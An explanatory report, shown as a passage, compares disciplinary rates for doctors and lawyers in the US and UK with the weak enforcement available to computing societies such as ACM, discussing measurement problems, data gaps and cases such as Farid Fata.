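# How often professional ethics codes are enforced: engineering and computing compared with medicine and law, and what AI developers' duties would need

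## What professional discipline is and how its rate is measured

Professional discipline is the process by which a body with authority over a profession investigates a practitioner accused of breaking its rules and imposes a penalty if it finds a breach. Medicine, law, engineering and computing each have a code of ethics, a written statement of what members must and must not do, but the consequences of breaking it differ greatly. A doctor can lose the right to treat patients. The computing profession itself can at most expel a programmer from a professional society, and most programmers never joined one. This difference now matters for artificial intelligence because people who build and test AI models need no personal licence, and anyone who wants to give them enforceable duties has to ask why enforcement worked or failed elsewhere.

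### Licensing boards and professional societies

A licensing board is a public body that grants the legal right to practise and can take it away. In the United States, states do most of this licensing, so the country has dozens of medical boards. According to *About Physician Discipline*, a guide from the Federation of State Medical Boards, a board that receives a complaint can investigate, hold hearings, fine or reprimand the doctor, order probation, or suspend or revoke the licence. For lawyers, the power belongs to each state's supreme court, which usually acts through an agency that does the work of a licensing board. Illinois's court, for example, created its Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission in 1973. According to a paper published by CIAJ, a Canadian legal institute, fees paid by lawyers fund most such systems.

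Professional societies such as the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the engineers' society IEEE are voluntary associations, and their heaviest penalty is loss of membership and its privileges. Expulsion does not stop a person from working. Anderson, Johnson and colleagues write in *Using the New ACM Code of Ethics in Decision Making* that professions once hoped a code and an ethics review board would deter misconduct, and that the public would then trust the profession to regulate itself.

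### Codes of ethics and binding rules

A code of ethics gains legal force only when a public authority adopts it, or adopts something drawn from it. Law has gone further in this than any other profession. The American Bar Association, a voluntary society, adopted its first ethical canons in 1908, basing them mainly on the Alabama bar's 1887 code. According to the *Preface* to its current model rules, the association's standards have served ever since as models for the law governing lawyers. The Kansas Supreme Court, for example, adopts the rules in its *Kansas Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) as its own and makes any violation grounds for discipline.

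Binding rules cover only part of ethics. In the commentary it publishes with the District's rules for lawyers, the D.C. Bar accepts that no set of rules can exhaust the moral considerations that should guide a lawyer. In the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules*, "shall" and "shall not" mark conduct that can lead to discipline, while "may" marks an area of judgement where a lawyer should not be disciplined.

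A state statute called the Medical Practice Act defines unprofessional conduct for doctors. The usual grounds include sexual misconduct and substandard care, but also poor record keeping and missed continuing education, so some of the doctors in a disciplinary count did nothing that most people would call unethical. ACM, by contrast, applies its code of ethics as a condition of membership, with no statute behind it.

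### Lawsuits, dismissal and prosecution

If a surgeon operates while drunk and injures a patient, the patient can sue for malpractice and win damages. The hospital can dismiss the surgeon, which ends the job but leaves the licence intact. A prosecutor can bring criminal charges that may lead to prison. Separately, the licensing board can suspend or revoke the licence, which bars the surgeon from practising anywhere in that state.

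The American Bar Association's *Rule 18* (2020), part of a model procedure for the states, classifies disciplinary proceedings against lawyers as neither civil nor criminal but "sui generis" (of their own kind). The association's commentary treats them as licensing proceedings. *Disciplinary Charges Have Been Filed Against You* (Phalen, 2023) warns accused lawyers in Washington to read the board's rules because the procedure differs from that of a civil or criminal court.

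Criminal and civil cases can lead to professional discipline. A felony conviction is a common reason to discipline a doctor, and some medical boards open an investigation after a doctor reaches a certain number of malpractice settlements. But the FSMB cautions against treating a settlement as proof of bad practice, since insurers sometimes settle weak claims to save money and doctors in some specialties are sued far more often than others. Disciplinary bodies may also wait for the courts. The model rule for lawyers allows a pause when a pending case involves much the same allegations, and ACM can postpone a complaint until a lawsuit or government investigation has ended.

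### How a complaint moves through the system

Complaints to a medical board come from patients, other health professionals, hospitals, government agencies and boards in other states. At ACM, a complainant normally has 180 days from the alleged breach, though the chair of its ethics committee can accept a late complaint or start a case without a complaint. The American Bar Association rejects such deadlines for lawyers because it considers misconduct relevant to fitness to practise no matter how long ago it happened.

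Someone then has to decide whether the body can act on the complaint. Under the Louisiana Supreme Court's *La. R. Sup. Ct. 11*, disciplinary counsel (the official who investigates and prosecutes lawyers) must decline a complaint if its allegations would not amount to misconduct even if true. ACM's chair may decline to pursue any complaint, but ordinarily drops those that lack enough facts or seem to be made in bad faith.

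An investigation follows the complaint. In Pennsylvania, according to the Disciplinary Board's *The Discipline Process*, disciplinary counsel notifies the lawyer and asks for a formal statement of position. Counsel then either dismisses the complaint or recommends anything from an informal admonition to formal charges, and a hearing committee member reviews the recommendation. In Alabama, under a rule published by the Alabama Judicial System, the state bar's general counsel chooses between dismissal, a private or public reprimand, and formal charges without a formal hearing. Many cases can therefore end, with or without a penalty, before anyone holds a hearing. Medical boards can suspend a licence before they finish investigating if patients face immediate harm.

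A full hearing looks much like a trial. Under the model rules, an accused lawyer has the right to notice of the charges, to counsel, and to cross-examine witnesses and subpoena evidence. Disciplinary counsel must prove the charges by "clear and convincing evidence", a standard between the usual civil and criminal ones. ACM's procedure, in the version in force in 2022, reached a hearing only if the member rejected the chair's recommended remedy. The society's governing council, or a panel of three council members picked at random, then heard the case in private. The council needed to find a breach more likely than not, a lower standard than the lawyers', but three-quarters of all its members had to vote for the finding, which may well be harder to get.

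Penalties for doctors range from a compulsory course or a fine, through reprimand, probation and limits on practice such as a ban on prescribing, to suspension or revocation of their licence. Some doctors surrender their licence while still under investigation. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) can send a letter of admonishment, bar a member from its conferences or publications, suspend the member, or expel them.

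A lawyer's final appeal goes to a court. At ACM, an Appeals Committee now hears members' appeals, which the society's president heard under the 2022 procedure. A member has 30 days to appeal and must present new material or other substantive information.

Publication is the last step, and the one where practice varies most. Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 16* (2020), a lawyer's case stays confidential until disciplinary counsel finds probable cause and serves formal charges. After that, the public can see most of the record. ACM keeps its proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can, and may choose whether to tell members that the council voted for a sanction.

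### Two measures of enforcement

The disciplinary rate relates penalties to the number of people who could have received one:

disciplinary rate = 1,000 × penalties ÷ (people covered × years)

A hypothetical board with 20,000 licensees imposes 48 penalties in three years. Its licensees account for 60,000 person-years, so the rate is 1,000 × 48 ÷ 60,000, or 0.8 penalties per 1,000 licensees per year.

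The other useful measure is the share of complaints that end in a penalty. If the same board resolved 1,200 complaints in those three years, the share is 48 ÷ 1,200, or 4%. The board resolved 20 complaints per 1,000 licensees per year, and 4% of 20 gives the rate of 0.8 penalties per 1,000 licensees per year. A rate can be low because few people complain or because few complaints end in a penalty, and looking at both the complaint rate and the share penalized shows which.

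Finding the share of complaints that end in a penalty requires following one set of complaints until every case is closed, which can take years. Dividing one year's penalties by the same year's complaints distorts the share when complaints are rising or falling quickly. The North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report*, for example, lists 3,938 cases opened and 3,842 closed in the year, but these are not the same cases.

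### Why a low rate is ambiguous

Setting aside mistaken penalties, the disciplinary rate is the product of four quantities: how many breaches people commit, the share that someone reports, the share of those reports that fall within the body's scope, and the share of those that the body proves and penalises. Only the product is visible, so professions with very different numbers of breaches can have the same rate. For example, the rate is 0.8 per 1,000 people a year whether a profession has 2 breaches per 1,000 and penalises 40% of them or has 80 and penalises 1%.

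A low rate of discipline may reflect good conduct, but it may also reflect clients who cannot recognise a breach, colleagues who do not report one, rules that do not cover the misconduct, or a board with too few investigators. A high rate is similarly ambiguous, though it does show that some rules are being enforced.

Comparing similar places is the most useful way to tell whether differences in discipline rates come from the boards or the doctors. Oshel and Steinbrook's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen, assumes that doctors in one state are no more likely to be incompetent or dishonest than doctors in another. Ohio's board nevertheless took serious action at almost 11 times the rate of neighbouring Indiana's, which the report attributes to differences between the boards. That conclusion depends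 on the assumption, but a gap that large is hard to explain otherwise. Changes over time also support it. Pennsylvania's board for MDs took 30 serious actions in 2021 and none in 2023, and its doctors' conduct is unlikely to have improved that quickly.

Harris and Byhoff (2017), in *Variations by state in physician disciplinary actions by US medical licensure boards*, found that disciplinary rates varied about fourfold across states, even after adjusting for statistical reliability. The article *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* links some characteristics of the boards to higher rates of severe discipline.

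Humayun Chaudhry, as head of the FSMB, urged readers not to rank boards because their funding, staffing and legal constraints differ so much, HealthLeaders reported. That is a fair defence of the members of a low-ranking board, but it doesn't make a low rate a sign of good conduct among doctors, since thin funding and restrictive laws often weaken enforcement. Comparing boards also can't show what the right rate would be. Gavin, in *For Doctors Behaving Badly, Punishments Vary by State*, quotes Harris admitting that nobody knows. Ohio's rate may be too low as well.

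Independent signs of misconduct offer another check. Hospitals can restrict a doctor's right to treat patients on their premises, and Oshel and Steinbrook found that almost half the doctors with a reported restriction of more than 30 days had never faced any board action. This is probably better evidence than their figures on malpractice payments, given the FSMB's point about insurers. Neither check detects misconduct that nobody reported anywhere. *Cross-Sectional Analysis of the 1039 U.S. Physicians*, a study of sexual misconduct reports, recognises that a large random survey of patients could detect it, but had no such survey to use.

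### Where comparisons go wrong

The choice of denominator causes the most trouble in measuring the rate of discipline. The *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* (2025) reports 1,082,187 physicians holding 1,671,477 licences, because 24% of them have more than one. Dividing penalties by licences instead of people therefore lowers the rate by about 35%. Oshel and Steinbrook's national average of 0.81 serious actions per 1,000 licensees implies a base of roughly 1.5 million, so it is in effect a rate per licence. Harris and Byhoff used the number of doctors practising in each state. Some researchers also use a different multiplier. *Characteristics of Internal Medicine Physicians Disciplined by Professional Colleges in Canada* gives rates per 10,000 physician-years, which look ten times larger than rates per 1,000.

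The definition of a "serious" disciplinary action has also changed. It generally means one that limits or ends a person's ability to practise. Wolfe, Lurie and colleagues (2006), in an earlier Public Citizen ranking, counted probation as serious. Oshel and Steinbrook leave it out, arguing that boards cannot enforce most probation conditions and that these often change little in a doctor's practice. KFF Health News' *Information on Doctors from State Medical Boards Often Lacks Details* (2002) gives Public Citizen's rate for 2001 as 3.36 per 1,000, about four times the recent figure. Some of the fall since then may be real, but the definition and the data source both changed, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

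Discipline totals also depend on whether they include mild penalties. In *Medical malpractice in Norway*, 57% of the disciplinary actions were warnings, so leaving them out would cut the count by more than half. Under Maryland's *Rule 19-715*, a letter of admonition to a lawyer "is not discipline". Montana treats an admonition as discipline but can impose it privately, according to a court opinion published by Justia, and a public count would miss those private admonitions. The way a professional society divides its cases also affects the count. ACM handles breaches of its publication policies, its harassment policy and its code of ethics under separate procedures, according to ACM SIGARCH's *Disclosure Committee Report* (2023), so a count of code cases alone would miss most plagiarism.

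One person can appear several times in a count of disciplinary cases. The Canadian study covers 899 cases but only 780 physicians. In the United States the FSMB alerts a doctor's other boards within 24 hours of a disciplinary action, and each can then open its own case, so a single act may lead to penalties in several states. A single order can also contain several penalties. Oshel and Steinbrook count each report to the national data bank once, however many actions it lists. Counting the actions instead would give a higher number.

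Discipline rates for recent years nearly always look too low at first. American boards have 30 days to report an action to the national data bank, but some miss the deadline by months. New York's count of serious actions for 2021, for example, later rose by 26. In very small bodies, chance can also distort the rate. Vermont's osteopathic board had 492 licensees in 2022, so one extra action in three years would raise its annual rate by 0.68 per 1,000, which is most of the national average. Oshel and Steinbrook average over three years and do not rank boards with fewer than 5,000 licensees. Any comparison with a small professional society would need the same precautions.

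## Medicine: how often doctors are disciplined and for what

American medical boards take serious action against roughly one doctor in a thousand each year, and the United Kingdom's regulator restricts or removes fewer than one in two thousand. Both figures come from public records, but the American reporting system has gaps, and at least one state's numbers are plainly wrong.

### Serious actions in the United States

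Oshel and Steinbrook call an action serious if it had "a clear impact on a physician's ability to practice". They count revocations, suspensions, emergency restrictions, limits on practice, refusals to renew a licence, and licences that doctors surrendered while under investigation, but not reprimands, fines or probation. By this definition, the 64 boards took 1,493 serious actions in 2019, 1,235 in 2020, 1,289 in 2021, 1,250 in 2022 and 1,196 in 2023. The numbers were higher before the pandemic, but Oshel and Steinbrook say they cannot tell how much of the drop was due to COVID-19.

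The average rate fell from 0.92 serious actions per 1,000 licensees in 2019–2021 to 0.81 in 2021–2023. About half of the fall came from boards taking 94 fewer actions a year, a drop of 7%. The rest came from growth in the licensee count, which rose by almost 98,000 between 2020 and 2022. Some of that growth may be second licences, so part of the fall may be unrelated to enforcement.

Late reporting probably explains a little more of the decline. After Public Citizen first counted the actions for 2021, eleven boards alone added 100 late reports. The 2023 count is as early as that first 2021 count was. If it grows by as much, it will reach about 1,300, which would erase the decline since 2021 but not the larger drop between 2019 and 2020. Public Citizen's website still carried the 2021–2023 edition of Oshel and Steinbrook in July 2026, so these are its most recent national figures.

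According to *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?*, boards discipline about 0.5% of physicians a year, and "0.1% of these" face severe action. Read literally, that would be about five doctors nationwide, so the 0.1% must refer to all physicians. Applying both percentages to the physician count in the *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* gives about 5,400 disciplined doctors a year, of whom about 1,100 face severe action. The severe-action figure is close to Public Citizen's. About four in five disciplined doctors therefore seem to receive something milder than a suspension or revocation.

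### The National Practitioner Data Bank

Nearly all national figures on serious discipline come from the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that Congress created in 1986 and that has collected reports since September 1990. Licensing boards must report their penalties to it, and malpractice insurers must report every payment they make on behalf of a doctor. Hospitals must report any restriction of more than 30 days on a doctor's right to treat patients there. They must also check the database before giving a doctor that right, and every two years afterwards.

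Medical boards have no such duty to check. A board can pay $2.50 per doctor per year to receive an alert within 24 hours of any new report, yet Oshel and Steinbrook found that 32 boards had enrolled no doctors in 2023. Covering every American medical licence would cost less than $4 million a year at that price. The FSMB also alerts boards to discipline in other states, but a board that relies on those alerts may never learn of a hospital's restriction on a doctor or a malpractice payment.

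The public cannot look up a doctor in the Data Bank, but researchers, including Public Citizen, can use an anonymous version. Gaps in the reporting rules keep some events out of it. If a hospital lets a doctor resign just before it opens an investigation, it has nothing to report. An insurer can avoid a report by encouraging a patient to ask for compensation orally, because only payments on written demands count. A "corporate shield" loophole also keeps some payments off individual doctors' records, which matters more now that most American doctors work for hospitals or health systems.

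### Pennsylvania's missing year

The FSMB's Humayun Chaudhry recommended following one state over time instead of ranking boards, HealthLeaders reported. Pennsylvania shows that this can mislead too. Oshel and Steinbrook called the fall to zero serious actions at its board for MDs (doctors with the standard medical degree) "particularly alarming". They note that the Data Bank confirmed it had received no new serious actions for 2023 and, in July 2024, listed all of Pennsylvania's boards as compliant with their reporting duties.

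That confirms what the Data Bank held. It doesn't establish what the board did, and the Pennsylvania Department of State (2026), which oversees the board, publishes a different record:

| Pennsylvania State Board of Medicine | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocations | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Suspensions that took effect | 27 | 17 | 17 |
| Voluntary surrenders | 30 | 10 | 11 |
| Total of these three | 61 | 29 | 33 |
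| Public Citizen's count of serious actions | 30 | 13 | 0 |

Part of the gap comes from differences in what is counted. The board also licenses people who are not doctors. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Disciplinary Actions April 2023* (2023) lists several of them under the Board of Medicine, with licence numbers that do not begin with "MD". Some doctors may also have surrendered their licences when no investigation was open, and Public Citizen would not count those surrenders. Together these differences could explain why Public Citizen's count is about half the state's in 2021 and 2022.

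They cannot explain a count of zero. The same April list shows five holders of MD licences whom the board suspended, or who surrendered their licences, between February and April 2023. Judge Wojcik (2024) recounts in *P.R. Tumpati, M.D. v. State Board of Medicine (BPOA)* that in October the board suspended a weight-loss doctor for three years, including one year of active suspension. So the board kept disciplining doctors, and its reports either did not reach the Data Bank or arrived in a form that was not counted as serious. The count for Pennsylvania's separate board for osteopathic doctors also drops to zero in 2023, which suggests a problem in the department that runs both.

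If Public Citizen had counted half of the state's total in 2023, as it usually does, it would have recorded about 16 serious actions by the board that year. The board's three-year rate would rise from 0.26 to about 0.35 per 1,000, and its rank from 52nd to 50th of 54. The board would still look lenient, but its count would not have collapsed, and Pennsylvania's fall to zero could not be used as evidence that boards change faster than doctors do.

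The state's total of 812 disciplinary entries for 2021–2025 includes 143 decisions to reinstate a licence. Excluding those leaves 669 entries against 18,447 closed cases, so at most 3.6% of cases ended in a penalty.

### Do the boards differ, or the doctors?

Ohio's medical board took 290 serious disciplinary actions in three years, or 1.82 per 1,000 licensees a year. Indiana's took 16, or 0.17 per 1,000 a year. The difference is too large to be due to chance, because at the national rate Indiana would have taken about 78. Of the 54 ranked boards, 40 had less than half of Ohio's rate.

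Oshel and Steinbrook infer that discipline rates vary because the boards differ, not the doctors, and some of their own figures can test this. Thirteen states have one board for MDs and another for doctors of osteopathic medicine (DOs), who hold a different degree but also practise as physicians. In Oklahoma the osteopathic board took 20 serious actions over three years among 3,694 licensees, while the MD board took 15 among 13,125. That is 1.80 and 0.38 actions per 1,000 licensees per year, though both groups of doctors draw on the same population of patients. The two groups might differ in their specialties, but probably not by enough to produce a nearly fivefold gap, and in California the two boards' rates are almost identical (0.69 and 0.73). These are small numbers, but they support the view that boards strongly affect how often doctors are disciplined.

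Changes over time suggest the same. The Kentucky board's rate fell from 2.29 in 2017–2019 to 1.29 in 2021–2023, and the Massachusetts rate fell from 1.03 to 0.49 over a shorter period. The Pennsylvania case, though, is a reason to check both states' own records before relying on these figures.

A high discipline rate may still not mean that a board is diligent, because boards often copy another state's penalty automatically, without investigating the doctor themselves. *Medical Board Discipline of Physicians for Spreading Medical Misinformation* (Saver, 2024) examined the public records of 3,128 proceedings in the five most populous states, from January 2020 to May 2023 (March 2022 for Texas). In 1,102 of them, or 35%, at least one ground for discipline fell into a catch-all category made up mostly of these copied penalties.

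Medical boards differ widely in how many doctors they penalise, and differences among doctors probably explain little of this. But the ranking of boards reflects copying and paperwork as well as diligence. If every board had matched Ohio's rate in 2023, the country would have seen 2,803 serious disciplinary actions instead of 1,196.

### The United Kingdom

The General Medical Council (GMC) regulates all UK doctors and keeps a single register, so no doctor is counted twice when calculating rates. *GMC publishes fitness to practise data for doctors* gives 410,566 registered doctors in 2025 and 13,465 concerns about them, 25% more than in 2024. The GMC does not yet fully understand the increase.

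Staff first decide whether a concern meets the legal threshold for a full investigation, which depends on its seriousness, the risk to patients or public confidence, and whether the GMC is the right body to deal with it. They closed 12,146 concerns, or 90%, at that stage. Where the information is unclear they can make a limited enquiry before deciding. According to the General Medical Council's *Concerns about fitness to practise* (2026), 997 concerns led to a formal investigation. Two case examiners, one medically qualified and one lay, then review the evidence. In 2025 they considered 679 cases:

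- They closed 309 with no further action.
- They gave 110 doctors a warning and 16 advice.
- They agreed "undertakings", which are restrictions that the doctor accepts without a hearing, with 60.
- They sent 184 to a tribunal.

A separate service runs the tribunals and held 160 hearings that year. The tribunals found 124 doctors' fitness to practise impaired. They struck 48 off the register, suspended 68 and put conditions on the licences of seven. These figures cover decisions made in 2025, so many of the tribunal cases began as concerns in earlier years.

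Charlie Massey, the GMC's chief executive, said that cases requiring action accounted for "just 3% of all registered doctors". That figure is roughly the number of concerns divided by the number of doctors, and the GMC closed most of those concerns without investigating. The 60 undertakings and 123 tribunal sanctions total 183 restrictions or removals, or 0.045% of doctors (0.45 per 1,000).

The closest American equivalent is about 1.15 serious actions a year per 1,000 physicians, which is Public Citizen's annual average of 1,245 divided by the number of physicians instead of licences. That is two and a half times the UK rate, but the true gap must be smaller. The American count includes emergency suspensions and can include the same doctor in several states, while the UK figure leaves out the temporary orders that tribunals impose during an investigation. If a third of the American actions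 were duplicates, the rate would still be about 0.75. American boards therefore probably restrict a larger share of doctors, although Indiana's board falls well below the UK rate even on the per-licence measure.

More complaints do not seem to lead to more penalties. According to the *2025 NC Medical Board Annual Report* (2026), the North Carolina board's yearly investigations have risen by more than 70% since 2020. Public Citizen counted 29 serious actions by that board in 2020 and 24 in 2023.

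### What doctors are disciplined for

Saver's study is the most useful source on causes because research assistants with legal training read the documents in each case instead of relying on a database category. They recorded every ground that the board relied on, which came to 6,655 grounds across the 3,128 proceedings, or about two each. Saver reports most results as a share of all grounds. The share of proceedings is easier to interpret, and it gives a different impression:

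| Ground for discipline | Times cited | Share of all grounds | Share of proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence or incompetence | 1,911 | 29% | 61% |
| Other, mostly copied from another state | 1,102 | 17% | 35% |
| Poor record-keeping | 990 | 15% | 32% |
| Inappropriate prescribing | 901 | 14% | 29% |
| Criminal activity | 599 | 9% | 19% |
| Alcohol or substance abuse | 320 | 5% | 10% |
| Sexual or boundary misconduct with patients | 198 | 3% | 6% |

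The remaining grounds include fraud, physical or mental impairment, breaches of confidentiality and missed continuing education. Purely administrative lapses are therefore a small part of the total, unless one counts record-keeping lapses, which could easily accompany a finding of poor care. Complaints follow a similar pattern. Just over half of the cases that the North Carolina Medical Board opened in 2025 mainly alleged substandard care, with 1,545 concerning care outside prescribing and 535 concerning prescribing.

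Earlier research found that serious penalties mostly involved impairment, sexual relations with patients, danger to patients or crime. Saver suggests that the pandemic may have drawn boards' attention away from substance abuse and sexual misconduct. A simpler explanation may be that this study includes every public sanction, including reprimands, and negligence may often lead to a mild one. In the UK, where only the most serious cases reach a tribunal, more than 90% of tribunal cases in 2025 involved misconduct, a criminal conviction or both.

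Substance use accounted for 76% of the physician license actions counted in *Patterns in Actions Against Physician Licenses Related to Substance Use* (Rotenstein, Dadlani and colleagues, 2022), but this is not its share of all discipline. The study included only Data Bank actions whose main reason was substance use, psychological impairment or physical impairment. There were 5,032 of these between 2004 and 2020, of which 3,841 were for substance use. Because the study left out negligence, prescribing, fraud and sexual misconduct, the Becker's Hospital Review headline *76% of physician license actions related to substance abuse* is misleading. In Saver's five states, substance abuse accounted for about one proceeding in ten. Rotenstein and colleagues also found that substance-use actions fell from 5.6 to 1.6 per 10,000 physicians a year over the period, though their data cannot show whether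 fewer doctors were impaired or fewer were reported.

Sexual misconduct makes up a small share of proceedings, but its records are probably the least complete of any category because cases often depend on a patient's willingness to testify. The *Cross-Sectional Analysis of the 1039 U.S. Physicians* covers every doctor reported to the Data Bank for sexual misconduct between 2003 and 2013, an average of about 94 a year.

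Boards rarely punish some kinds of harm, such as medical misinformation. Saver found six proceedings for spreading it to the public and 21 for misinforming patients, and none ended in revocation. Two-thirds of boards had reported more complaints about misinformation in 2021. Saver points to free-speech law, the difficulty of proving a claim false, and boards' limited budgets, which may lead them to favour offences that a court has already proved. California's board, for instance, made Simone Gold's licence inactive after she pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over the 2021 Capitol riot, but it had not sanctioned her for her very public promotion of discredited COVID-19 treatments.

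### Repeat offenders and the Fata case

Evidence on doctors who offend repeatedly is limited. Rotenstein and colleagues found that doctors with a substance-use action had an average of 4.5 licensure reports over their careers. The number of relapses may be lower, because one episode can lead to a suspension, then probation, then a change in its terms. The average also seems to be calculated per action rather than per doctor, which would give doctors with long records more weight. At its October 2023 meeting, the Texas Medical Board disciplined 24 physicians, two of them for violating an earlier order (*TMB Disciplines 24 Physicians at October Meeting*, 2023).

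There is stronger evidence that boards miss doctors with long records of problems elsewhere. Oshel and Steinbrook report that 9,837 physicians had five or more malpractice payments in the Data Bank by the end of 2023, and that 75% of them had never faced any board action, even a reprimand. Some of these doctors may have done nothing wrong, given the FSMB's caution about settlements. That is much less likely for the 933 doctors whom hospitals or similar bodies had judged an immediate threat to health or safety, yet boards had acted against only 54% of them.

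When boards do act, they can be slow. The Pennsylvania weight-loss doctor improperly examined patients, including an undercover state investigator, in 2017. The state filed charges in 2019 and held hearings in 2022 and 2023. The hearing examiner proposed a suspension that would not take effect if the doctor used a chaperone. Almost six years after the examinations, the board instead imposed a year's active suspension, partly to deter others.

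The case of Farid Fata, a cancer specialist in Michigan, is worse because the state had received a complaint about his clinic and closed it. Fata gave chemotherapy and other infusions to patients who did not need them, including some who did not have cancer. Prosecutors identified 553 such patients. In 2010 Angela Swantek, an oncology nurse who had visited the clinic for a job interview, complained to the state about how staff there gave the drugs. The state told her in 2011 that it had found no violation. Fata continued until August 2013, when his practice manager, George Karadsheh, went to the federal authorities and agents arrested Fata within days. He pleaded guilty to fraud and other charges in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to 45 years in prison in 2015.

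The disciplinary system failed in Fata's case at the investigation, when someone had to look closely enough at the treatment to see that it was wrong. Patients could hardly have done this themselves, since few people can tell whether they need chemotherapy. The rest of what the system needed was in place, since the state could remove Fata's licence, his conduct clearly broke the rules, and a trained witness complained about the clinic three years before his arrest. Some states also oblige doctors to report dangerous colleagues, but an office manager made the report that stopped Fata. Michigan isn't an especially lax state. Its MD board had the highest rate of serious actions of any ranked board in 2019–2021, at 1.76 per 1,000.

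## Law: how often lawyers are disciplined and for what

American courts and their agencies publicly discipline a little over two lawyers per 1,000 each year. They suspend or disbar up to 1.6 per 1,000, somewhat more than the 1.15 serious actions per 1,000 doctors. Most of this discipline protects clients. The response to lawyers whose misconduct harmed the public has been far less predictable.

### The national survey

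The American Bar Association is the only body that compiles national figures, which it collects from the states' disciplinary agencies. They are old. The association's 2022 profile of the profession still relied on its survey for 2019, which counted 2,308 disciplined lawyers, or about 0.2% of those practising, according to the Federalist Society's *Profile of the Legal Profession*. The survey for 2018 has a fuller breakdown, covering 45 states and the District of Columbia:

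| 2018 | Number | Per 1,000 active lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Active lawyers | 1,257,772 | – |
| Complaints | 83,073 | 66 |
| Lawyers publicly disciplined | 2,872 | 2.28 |
| Suspended | 1,374 | 1.09 |
| Disbarred | 631 | 0.50 |
| Placed on probation | 339 | 0.27 |
| Reprimanded, censured or admonished | 1,007 | 0.80 |

The number of disciplined lawyers was about 3.5% of the number of complaints. Some of the 2,872 disciplined lawyers received two penalties and were counted twice, so the combined rate for suspension and disbarment is an upper limit. California, which has the second-highest number of lawyers of any state, did not take part, and neither did four smaller states and part of New York.

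In the 2003 survey, agencies received 119,863 complaints, dismissed more than 62,000 without investigation and dropped another 45,000 after investigating, according to LawNext's *More than 6200 Lawyers Sanctioned* (2005). LawNext also reports that 79,150 complaints warranted formal charges, which can't be right, since its other figures leave fewer than 40,000 complaints at that stage. The survey recorded 3,725 public penalties and 2,495 private ones. If private penalties are still as common as they were then, a count of public discipline alone misses about two penalties in five. Leslie Levin, a law professor quoted in the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Reimagining Attorney Discipline*, points out that this secrecy also makes it hard to tell how many lawyers reoffend.

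Discipline rates vary among states about as widely for lawyers as for doctors. In 2018, Nevada publicly disciplined 7.8 lawyers per 1,000 and Delaware 0.9. A state that often disciplines one profession may not often discipline another. Ohio has the country's most active medical board, but its supreme court suspended or disbarred 74 lawyers from 2023 to 2025, according to the Ohio Board of Professional Conduct's *Disciplinary Case Statistics*. That count leaves out cases in which the lawyer never responded. Ohio has about 38,000 lawyers, so the rate is roughly 0.65 per 1,000 a year, a little over a third of the rate for its doctors.

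### Who runs lawyer discipline and who pays for it

Courts delegate the daily work of discipline. The D.C. Board on Professional Responsibility is the "adjudicative arm" of the District's Court of Appeals, according to the board's *Annual Report* (2025). Salaried lawyers and investigators usually build the case, and volunteers often judge it first. Massachusetts, for example, appoints panels of two lawyers and one layperson, according to the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *After the Complaint*.

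Lawyers' annual fees fund this work. In Illinois, $210 per lawyer goes to the disciplinary commission, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *ARDC Releases 2023 Annual Report*. Pennsylvania's board received $195 of a $275 fee in 2023–2024, according to the Pennsylvania Disciplinary Board's *Disciplinary Board Publishes 2023 Annual Report*. The fees give discipline a steady income that doesn't depend on a general state budget, but lawyers pay for every increase.

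In California, the legislature controls the fee lawyers pay. The Assembly's *AB 2784* (2026) would authorise a total of up to $553 per active lawyer for 2027. The legislature has also told the State Bar, which disciplines lawyers, to aim for a 15% staff vacancy rate by April 2027.

### California

That staffing target came as complaints reached a record. The State Bar of California's *Annual Discipline Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) counts 21,205 new cases in the year to June 2025, 17% more than the year before. The bar obtained discipline against 154 lawyers, down from 229. Of these, 69 lost their licences, 58 were suspended and put on probation, 11 were put on probation with a suspension that did not take effect, and 16 received a reproval (a reprimand).

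California has nearly 200,000 active lawyers and disciplines about 0.8 per 1,000, a third of the 2018 national rate. The gap is smaller for disbarment, at about 0.35 per 1,000 in California and 0.50 nationally. Excluding cases that began with a bank report or the bar's own inquiry, the state bar and its court closed about 17,100 complaints and imposed discipline in 195 of them, or 1.1%.

Diversion accounts for some of the missing mild penalties. The bar closes a minor case if the lawyer accepts a warning or completes training, and the outcome does not count as discipline. California closed 745 cases this way in the year. Washington State disciplined 42 lawyers in 2023 and diverted only 14 matters, according to Washington State Bar News' *2023 Snapshot* (2024).

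The recent fall also has a more ordinary cause. The bar took 411 cases to the State Bar Court, where full-time judges hear them, in fiscal 2023 and 311 in 2024, and penalties come after charges, sometimes years later. Drexel Bradshaw, a San Francisco lawyer who enriched himself from an elderly client's trust, faced charges in 2016, and the state supreme court ordered his disbarment in July 2025. Cases also take longer to reach the court, an average of 757 days for those that reached it in fiscal 2025, up from 517 in 2020.

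### England and Wales

Two bodies discipline solicitors, who make up most of the legal profession in England and Wales. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) investigates solicitors and can warn, fine or restrict them. Normally, only the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, an independent body that Parliament set up in 1974, can suspend solicitors or strike them off the register. The tribunal's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the tribunal's cost at £16.91 for each of 179,425 regulated people, who pay it through their practising fees.

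In the year to October 2024, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) dealt with 11,421 reports, closing 73% with no further action and sending 15% to investigation, according to its *Investigations and enforcement* (2026). The tribunal concluded 78 cases, striking off 42 solicitors and suspending 15. Those 57 solicitors represent 0.33 per 1,000 of the 173,495 people regulated in 2024, about a fifth of the American rate for suspension and disbarment. The SRA also put conditions on 224 practising certificates. Including these would raise the rate to about 1.6 per 1,000, but the SRA treats them as protective controls, which do not necessarily mean it has proved misconduct.

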